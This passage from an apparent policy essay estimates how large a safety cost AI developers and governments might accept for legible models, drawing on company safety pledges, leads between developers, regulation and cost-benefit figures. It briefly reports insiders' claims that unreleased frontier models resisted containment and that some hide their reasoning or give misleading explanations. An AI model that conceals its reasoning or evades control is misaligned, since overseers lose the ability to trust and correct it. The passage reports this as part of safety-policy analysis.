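| July 2023 | OpenAI's superalignment pledge | 20% of compute secured by then, of which the team reportedly got little | A promise attracts researchers and goodwill before it costs anything |
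| January 2025 | Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | 23.7% more inference compute and 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Customers want models that are hard to misuse |
| January 2026 | Later Constitutional Classifiers | Less compute than before, with 0.05% of traffic refused | The cost is small |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic's refusal to the Defense Department | Lost government business and a supply chain risk label | Goodwill among other customers and staff |
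| July to August 2026 | OpenAI's training pause | Two weeks for its latest models and less than two months for its largest run | Protection of its own systems |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's expanded monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute it monitors | Protection of its own systems |
| September 2026 | Limits on Astra | Advanced cybersecurity abilities for a few testers only | Lower risk of lawsuits and regulation |
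| October 2026 | Anthropic's suspension of internet access | Less realistic internal evaluations | Lower risk of another incident |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessors | Six Apollo staff for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks, among others | The White House accord |

### Promises that became conditional

Companies have also backed out of sacrifices they once said they would make for safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to Semafor, an earlier version committed Anthropic to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge.

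According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". When it announced RSP v3.0, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

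Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest found in public, took effect on July 8, 2026. It opens with a section called "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to GovAI's account of version 3.0, the recommendations include RAND Security Level 4, a demanding security standard that Anthropic no longer promises to meet on its own. The company did not lower any protection already in place, and it added regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals.

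Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its word. OpenAI's framework contributed to a real delay six months later, so those who conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything go too far. But a developer that accepts weeks of delay may not accept years. Anthropic's old pledge could have required it to stop indefinitely while rivals continued, and the company backed out of that commitment before it ever had to stop.

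In April 2025, OpenAI added its own condition that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause still drew criticism.

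The companies' conditions could have opposite effects on an expensive safe design. OpenAI's clause allows a careless developer to weaken the requirements on a careful one. Anthropic, according to GovAI, has promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can implement them at similar cost, so a careful competitor could raise Anthropic's standard. This promise spreads cheap safety measures much more readily than expensive ones. A legible world model that cost five times as much as an opaque one, for example, would probably not meet the condition of similar cost.

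### Models that staff do not want to release

Anthropic and OpenAI may soon face larger safety costs than any they have accepted so far. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Those models are far more capable than the public ones and have proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

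Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A third possibility is to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only limited products based on them. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

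Neither company committed to a particular delay in its reply. The employees' accounts are anonymous, but they are numerous, and the companies did not dismiss the concern. If either company kept its best model off the market for a year, it could lose much more revenue than monitoring would cost. But as with Model 2, it could still use the model to speed up its own research, so the decision would be weaker evidence that it is willing to fall behind.

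### How far this is from a legibility tax

To compare these costs with that of a legible model, we can convert delays into cost factors. Suppose effective compute grows 30- to 100-fold a year. A two-week delay to all of a company's work then corresponds to a cost factor of about 1.14 to 1.19, and a two-month delay to about 1.8 to 2.2. OpenAI's pause affected only some of its work, so the cost of the pause was probably lower. The overheads of Anthropic's first classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring correspond to factors of about 1.2 and apply to only part of the companies' inference.

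The worked estimate's middle case has a cost factor of 5.3, which would put a developer four to six months behind, and people would need another five months to read the model. A weight-sparse model with a cost factor of 100 would put the developer 12 to 16 months behind. Either delay would be several times the longest OpenAI has reported for a training run. The developer would also bear the extra cost with each new model, whereas OpenAI restarted its training once it had improved its security.

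These comparisons may understate the safety costs a company would accept if it were alarmed enough. OpenAI accepted most of its largest safety costs within weeks of a serious incident, after years in which it reportedly refused much smaller requests from its own safety researchers. Its willingness to accept such costs could change again, in either direction.

No frontier developer is known to have accepted a large loss of capability to make a model legible. OpenAI's weight-sparse networks are small research models. Guide Labs released a model that scores below others of its size, but it is not a frontier developer. The closest case is OpenAI's use of extra compute to monitor its models' reasoning and internal activity. The company has also promised to devote more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*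 (2026). Neither measure makes the models less capable. Mills' sources say that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and that some hide it or write misleading explanations.

A developer could in principle spend a similar 20% on a legible model for a restricted role. If the legible model cost 5.3 times as much to run as an opaque one, that budget would cover a role using just under 5% of the developer's compute. If it cost 100 times as much, the budget would cover only 0.2%. Training is the larger obstacle. In the worked estimate, 20% of the opaque predictor's total cost is $80 million, far less than the $533 million needed to train the legible one. The developer would need a much smaller legible model or a much larger budget than any frontier company has yet accepted for safety.

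## How large a cost could developers and regulators be expected to accept?

Hubinger's test of training competitiveness depends on a "reasonable lead", which Hubinger did not quantify. As a rough estimate from published scores, the leading developer seems to be between a few weeks and three months ahead of its nearest rival, so tripling the cost could use up the whole lead. A government that imposes the cost on every domestic developer can require a larger increase, until foreign developers catch up.

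### How far ahead are the leading developers?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, covers models from most of the main companies. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. As of mid-August 2026, Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. That difference equals about three weeks of progress at that rate and is smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

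Other American companies were further behind. In August, Google's score was one that the best released model had first reached about five months earlier. The lag was about six months for xAI and six to eight months for Meta, depending on whether a difference of 0.1 points counts. These figures predate Google's Gemini 4.

A lead can also disappear quickly. In late May, the best model from any company except OpenAI was Claude Opus 4.8, and an OpenAI model had passed its score 12 weeks earlier. Twelve days after releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic took first place with Fable 5. Companies finish training a model well before they release it, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic's unreleased models was probably much shorter than 12 weeks. A developer deciding whether its lead is large enough to accept the setback from a safe design has to guess how good its rivals' unreleased models are.

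Users may hardly notice which company is ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further from the frontier. Estimates of the gap depend heavily on who chooses the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, included private tests and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months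 on private ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later Chinese model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The table gives these and other estimates.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
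| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

The first estimate is lenient, because it counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the estimated gap to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 matched a score that an OpenAI model had passed a little over four months earlier.

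### Which cost factors would fit within these leads?

The table applies the lag formula, with effective compute growing 30- to 100-fold a year.

| Cost factor | Lag | Compared with the gaps above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 to 10 days | Shorter than almost any gap |
| 3 | 3 to 4 months | As long as OpenAI's apparent lead in late May 2026 |
| 10 | 6 to 8 months | Enough to fall level with most American rivals and many Chinese ones |
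| 100 | 12 to 16 months | Longer than almost every gap |

The leader can accept a cost factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 before its rivals catch up if it is a month ahead, or about 2.3 to 3.2 if it is three months ahead. Hubinger's team also has to keep part of its lead, and keeping half of a three-month lead would require a cost factor below about 1.5 to 1.8. The legible predictor in the worked estimate's middle case has a factor of 5.3, which is far above that limit.

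Some developers already work with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, so they are a useful test of what a cost factor of 10 might do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), was six months behind, which is at the low end of the lag that the formula gives for a factor of 10.

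The match is partly a coincidence, because these companies benefit from the leaders' work. They can copy published ideas and train on the answers of stronger models, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's essay offers a guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without removing it. The essay expresses more doubt about copying ideas, since the leaders can copy too. A company building legible models could also train them on an opaque model's answers, but only while someone kept building better opaque models.

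A lag of half a year does not necessarily ruin a company. According to CAISI, Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Such a lag may still lose a company most of its potential sales. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Some of that difference has other causes, such as lower prices and a different home market. The low prices also help the Chinese firms sell models that are behind, and the developer of a legible model that needed ten times the compute could not charge so little.

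### Would a 10% tax drive customers away?

Leike's claim that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive assumes that rivals sell something equally good. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety restrictions blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. The example also involves a difference in what users could do with the product, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a 10% difference in price.

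More recent evidence shows that many customers do move to cheaper models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text comparison and cost 40% less, according to Axios. *Are open models catching up* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the use of open models over the summer. Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

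But Cloutier and colleagues also put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion, so a large group of customers was still paying for expensive models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, its writer and many others still pay for the most intelligent model because it can do valuable work that other models cannot. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task falls sharply.

Model prices are also hard to compare to within 10%. Across seven tests, CAISI found that the total cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% less to 41% more than that of OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.4 mini. A customer with varied work might not notice a 10% increase in its average cost, but one that spends millions on a single repetitive task could.

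The developer can also absorb the cost, as OpenAI has done with its monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Raising that spending by 10% would add about $1 billion, or 6% of a quarter's revenue at the rate Cloutier and colleagues give, which is expensive but possible. Tripling the compute would add about $20 billion, more than the company's revenue for the quarter.

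Leike's claim therefore seems right for ordinary tasks that many models can do and too pessimistic for the most difficult work. If a legible model with a large cost factor trails the frontier by several months, it cannot do the difficult work for which customers willingly pay more. It would have to compete for ordinary tasks, where customers care most about price, against open models that are much cheaper to run.

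### What changes when everyone has to pay?

Leike's warning applies when nobody enforces a common standard. Suppose three developers are level, and a new law triples the compute each of them needs to build a safer design. All three fall three to four months behind where they would have been, but none falls behind the others. Customers cannot avoid this by switching developers, so they pay higher prices or wait longer for better models. The law can be worthwhile for the public, and it removes each developer's main reason to refuse the safer design.

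The burden may still fall more heavily on small developers. A small developer would pay about as much as a large one to build a library of labelled concepts, so a law requiring such a library could drive small developers out of the market. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for a library that everyone can use.

Under a national rule, domestic developers would still compete with foreign ones. If the nearest foreign developer is four months behind, a government could impose a cost factor of about 3 to 5 before its own developers lost their lead. With an eight-month gap, the limit would be about 10 to 20. These are upper limits because they assume the government only wants its developers to stay level, and politicians usually want to stay well ahead. In May 2026, President Trump abruptly postponed signing an order on AI models because he feared it would "get in the way of" American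 competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Following that order would have demanded far less of developers than building a legible world model.

A government can make foreign companies follow its rules when they sell in its market, as the European Union does. Local companies then don't lose customers at home to less careful rivals, but they may lose customers abroad. The rules also don't protect people at home from someone who uses an unregulated model in another country to attack them. Such a model can be dangerous even if it is well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Epoch AI puts that model six to seven months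 behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

### What have governments asked for so far?

The executive order that Trump eventually signed on June 2, 2026 sets up a voluntary review. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the resulting framework does not yet cover open models.

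If a developer stopped all work for those 30 days, the delay would correspond to a cost factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. In practice the factor is lower, because the developer can keep using the model internally and start training the next one.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed a much harsher measure on a single company. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,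 2026). DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. At an annual revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic would make about $3.4 billion in sales in that time, but it must have lost much less because customers could still use its other models. The episode shows that a government can remove a leading model from the market almost overnight. It is weak evidence that a government would accept a long delay, because the controls lasted less than three weeks and officials imposed them to protect national security.

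European and Californian law impose lasting duties. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to train it. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

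Neither law sets a price for these duties, and the best-known official estimate covers a different part of the EU Act. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9% of the system's value, or a cost factor of at most 1.09. A company that had to set up a new quality management system would pay considerably more. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

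The penalties also limit how much a law can make companies spend. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $2 billion. If that company spent $40 billion a year on compute, a rule that tripled its compute needs would cost an extra $80 billion a year, so paying the fine would be much cheaper. European regulators could still make compliance worthwhile by ordering the company to withdraw its model. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to enforce an expensive requirement.

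No law appears to require legible internals for frontier models. The closest requirement is probably the EU AI Act's rule that high-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A supplier could comply by providing good instructions and documentation, without making the system's world model readable. Political support for stricter state laws in the United States is uncertain. Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws.

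### How much safety would be worth buying?

Governments may so far have required much less than the public should want. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on preventing one death, about $10 million. If everyone faces a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, removing that risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is slightly more than 5% of GDP a year.

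We can write the calculation as

$$\text{annual spending per person} = \frac{L \times p \times e}{T},$$

where $L$ is the value of a life, $p$ is the risk, $e$ is the share of the risk that the spending removes and $T$ is the number of years. Jones's figure of 5% assumes that $e$ is 1, and Jones notes that the justified amount depends on how effective the spending is. If legible models would remove only a tenth of the risk, they would be worth about 0.5% of GDP a year. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, they would be worth 5% again.

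In most of the cases Jones considers with a fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. The investors' newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports his finding that the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk is half of his main assumption, and 5.9% if spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half. Counting the lives of children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%. A large budget is therefore justified if the risk is substantial, but the exact percentage depends on numbers that nobody can measure.

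To compare these percentages with cost factors, suppose that the US has five developers who each spend $40 billion a year on compute, as Anthropic now does, for a total of $200 billion, and that US GDP is $30 trillion. A cost factor of 1.1 would add spending equal to 0.07% of GDP, a factor of 3 would add 1.3%, and a factor of 10 would add 6%. A factor of 100 would add 66%, which no plausible estimate could justify. Jones's minimum of 1% would cover a factor of 2.5. These figures exclude the effects of the chip shortage and whatever people lose by getting more capable AI later.

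A cost can be worthwhile and still be more than people will pay, as Jones's comparison with Covid-19 illustrates. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. With GDP at about $65,000 per person, that is $2,600 each, or less than $1 million per death prevented if the measures removed the whole risk. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would have been worth more than ten times what the country gave up. If people gave up the same share of income for each percentage point of AI risk, they would give up about 0.7% of GDP a year for 20 years to address a 1% risk over that period.

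Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. If they are right, governments have neglected this kind of calculation before. People also reacted to Covid-19 when they could see others dying, but a legible world model would have to be ready before an AI catastrophe.

### Medicines and nuclear reactors

Regulators in other industries do impose cost factors as large as 3. In 2016, the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that drug companies spend about $1.4 billion in cash for each drug that reaches the American market, including the cost of drugs that fail. Testing in people accounts for $965 million of this, so development costs more than three times what it would if companies stopped after laboratory and animal testing. The time from the first human trial to approval averages about eight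 years.

Some of that testing would happen without any law, since companies want to know whether their drugs work. Still, the industry has operated under these requirements for decades. They apply to every company that sells in the United States, including foreign ones, and patents let the successful ones charge high prices afterwards. An untested drug also mainly harms the people who take it, so a country can protect its own patients even if other countries are careless, but it can't protect itself from a dangerous AI in the same way.

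The history of American nuclear power is less encouraging. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in 1990 that tightening regulation had quadrupled the real cost of building a reactor. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1979, and no reactor ordered later started operating until 2023. Cohen advocated nuclear power and may have overstated the effect of regulation, since slower growth in demand and high interest rates also hurt the industry. Utilities could instead build coal plants, which caused many deaths through air pollution but whose costs did not rise as much. Similarly, if a government required only some models to be legible, customers might switch to more dangerous models that the rule did not cover.

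### Who might accept which cost?

In the middle case of the worked estimate, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the money. The developer would finish 9 to 11 months late, including the time people need to read the model. A national law would let foreign developers catch up unless they were further behind than most current estimates suggest. Automating most of the reading would cut the total delay to about the current gap with China.

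The table gives a judgment for each size of cost, assuming the safe design replaces the opaque one in all of a developer's work. The strength of evidence is for whether anyone would accept the cost, not whether it would be worthwhile.

| Cost factor | Who might accept it | Under what conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | A leading developer acting alone | The measure also protects the company, or customers barely notice the cost | Strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted similar overheads on part of their work |
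| 1.2 to 1.5 | A leading developer under government pressure | The delay is about a month and the closest rivals face the same request | Moderate, from the voluntary 30-day review and the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 |
| About 3 | A national government, on behalf of all its developers | Foreign rivals are well over four months behind, and the public believes the danger is serious | Weak, since it rests on drug regulation and on estimates of what safety is worth |
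| About 10 | Several governments, including the United States and China | They can check that everybody complies, including developers of open models | Very weak, since no government has imposed anything similar on AI |
| About 100 | Probably nobody | Only a long international halt would allow enough time, and the design would still be too expensive for most uses | None for general use, though a role with about 0.1% of a developer's compute could be affordable |
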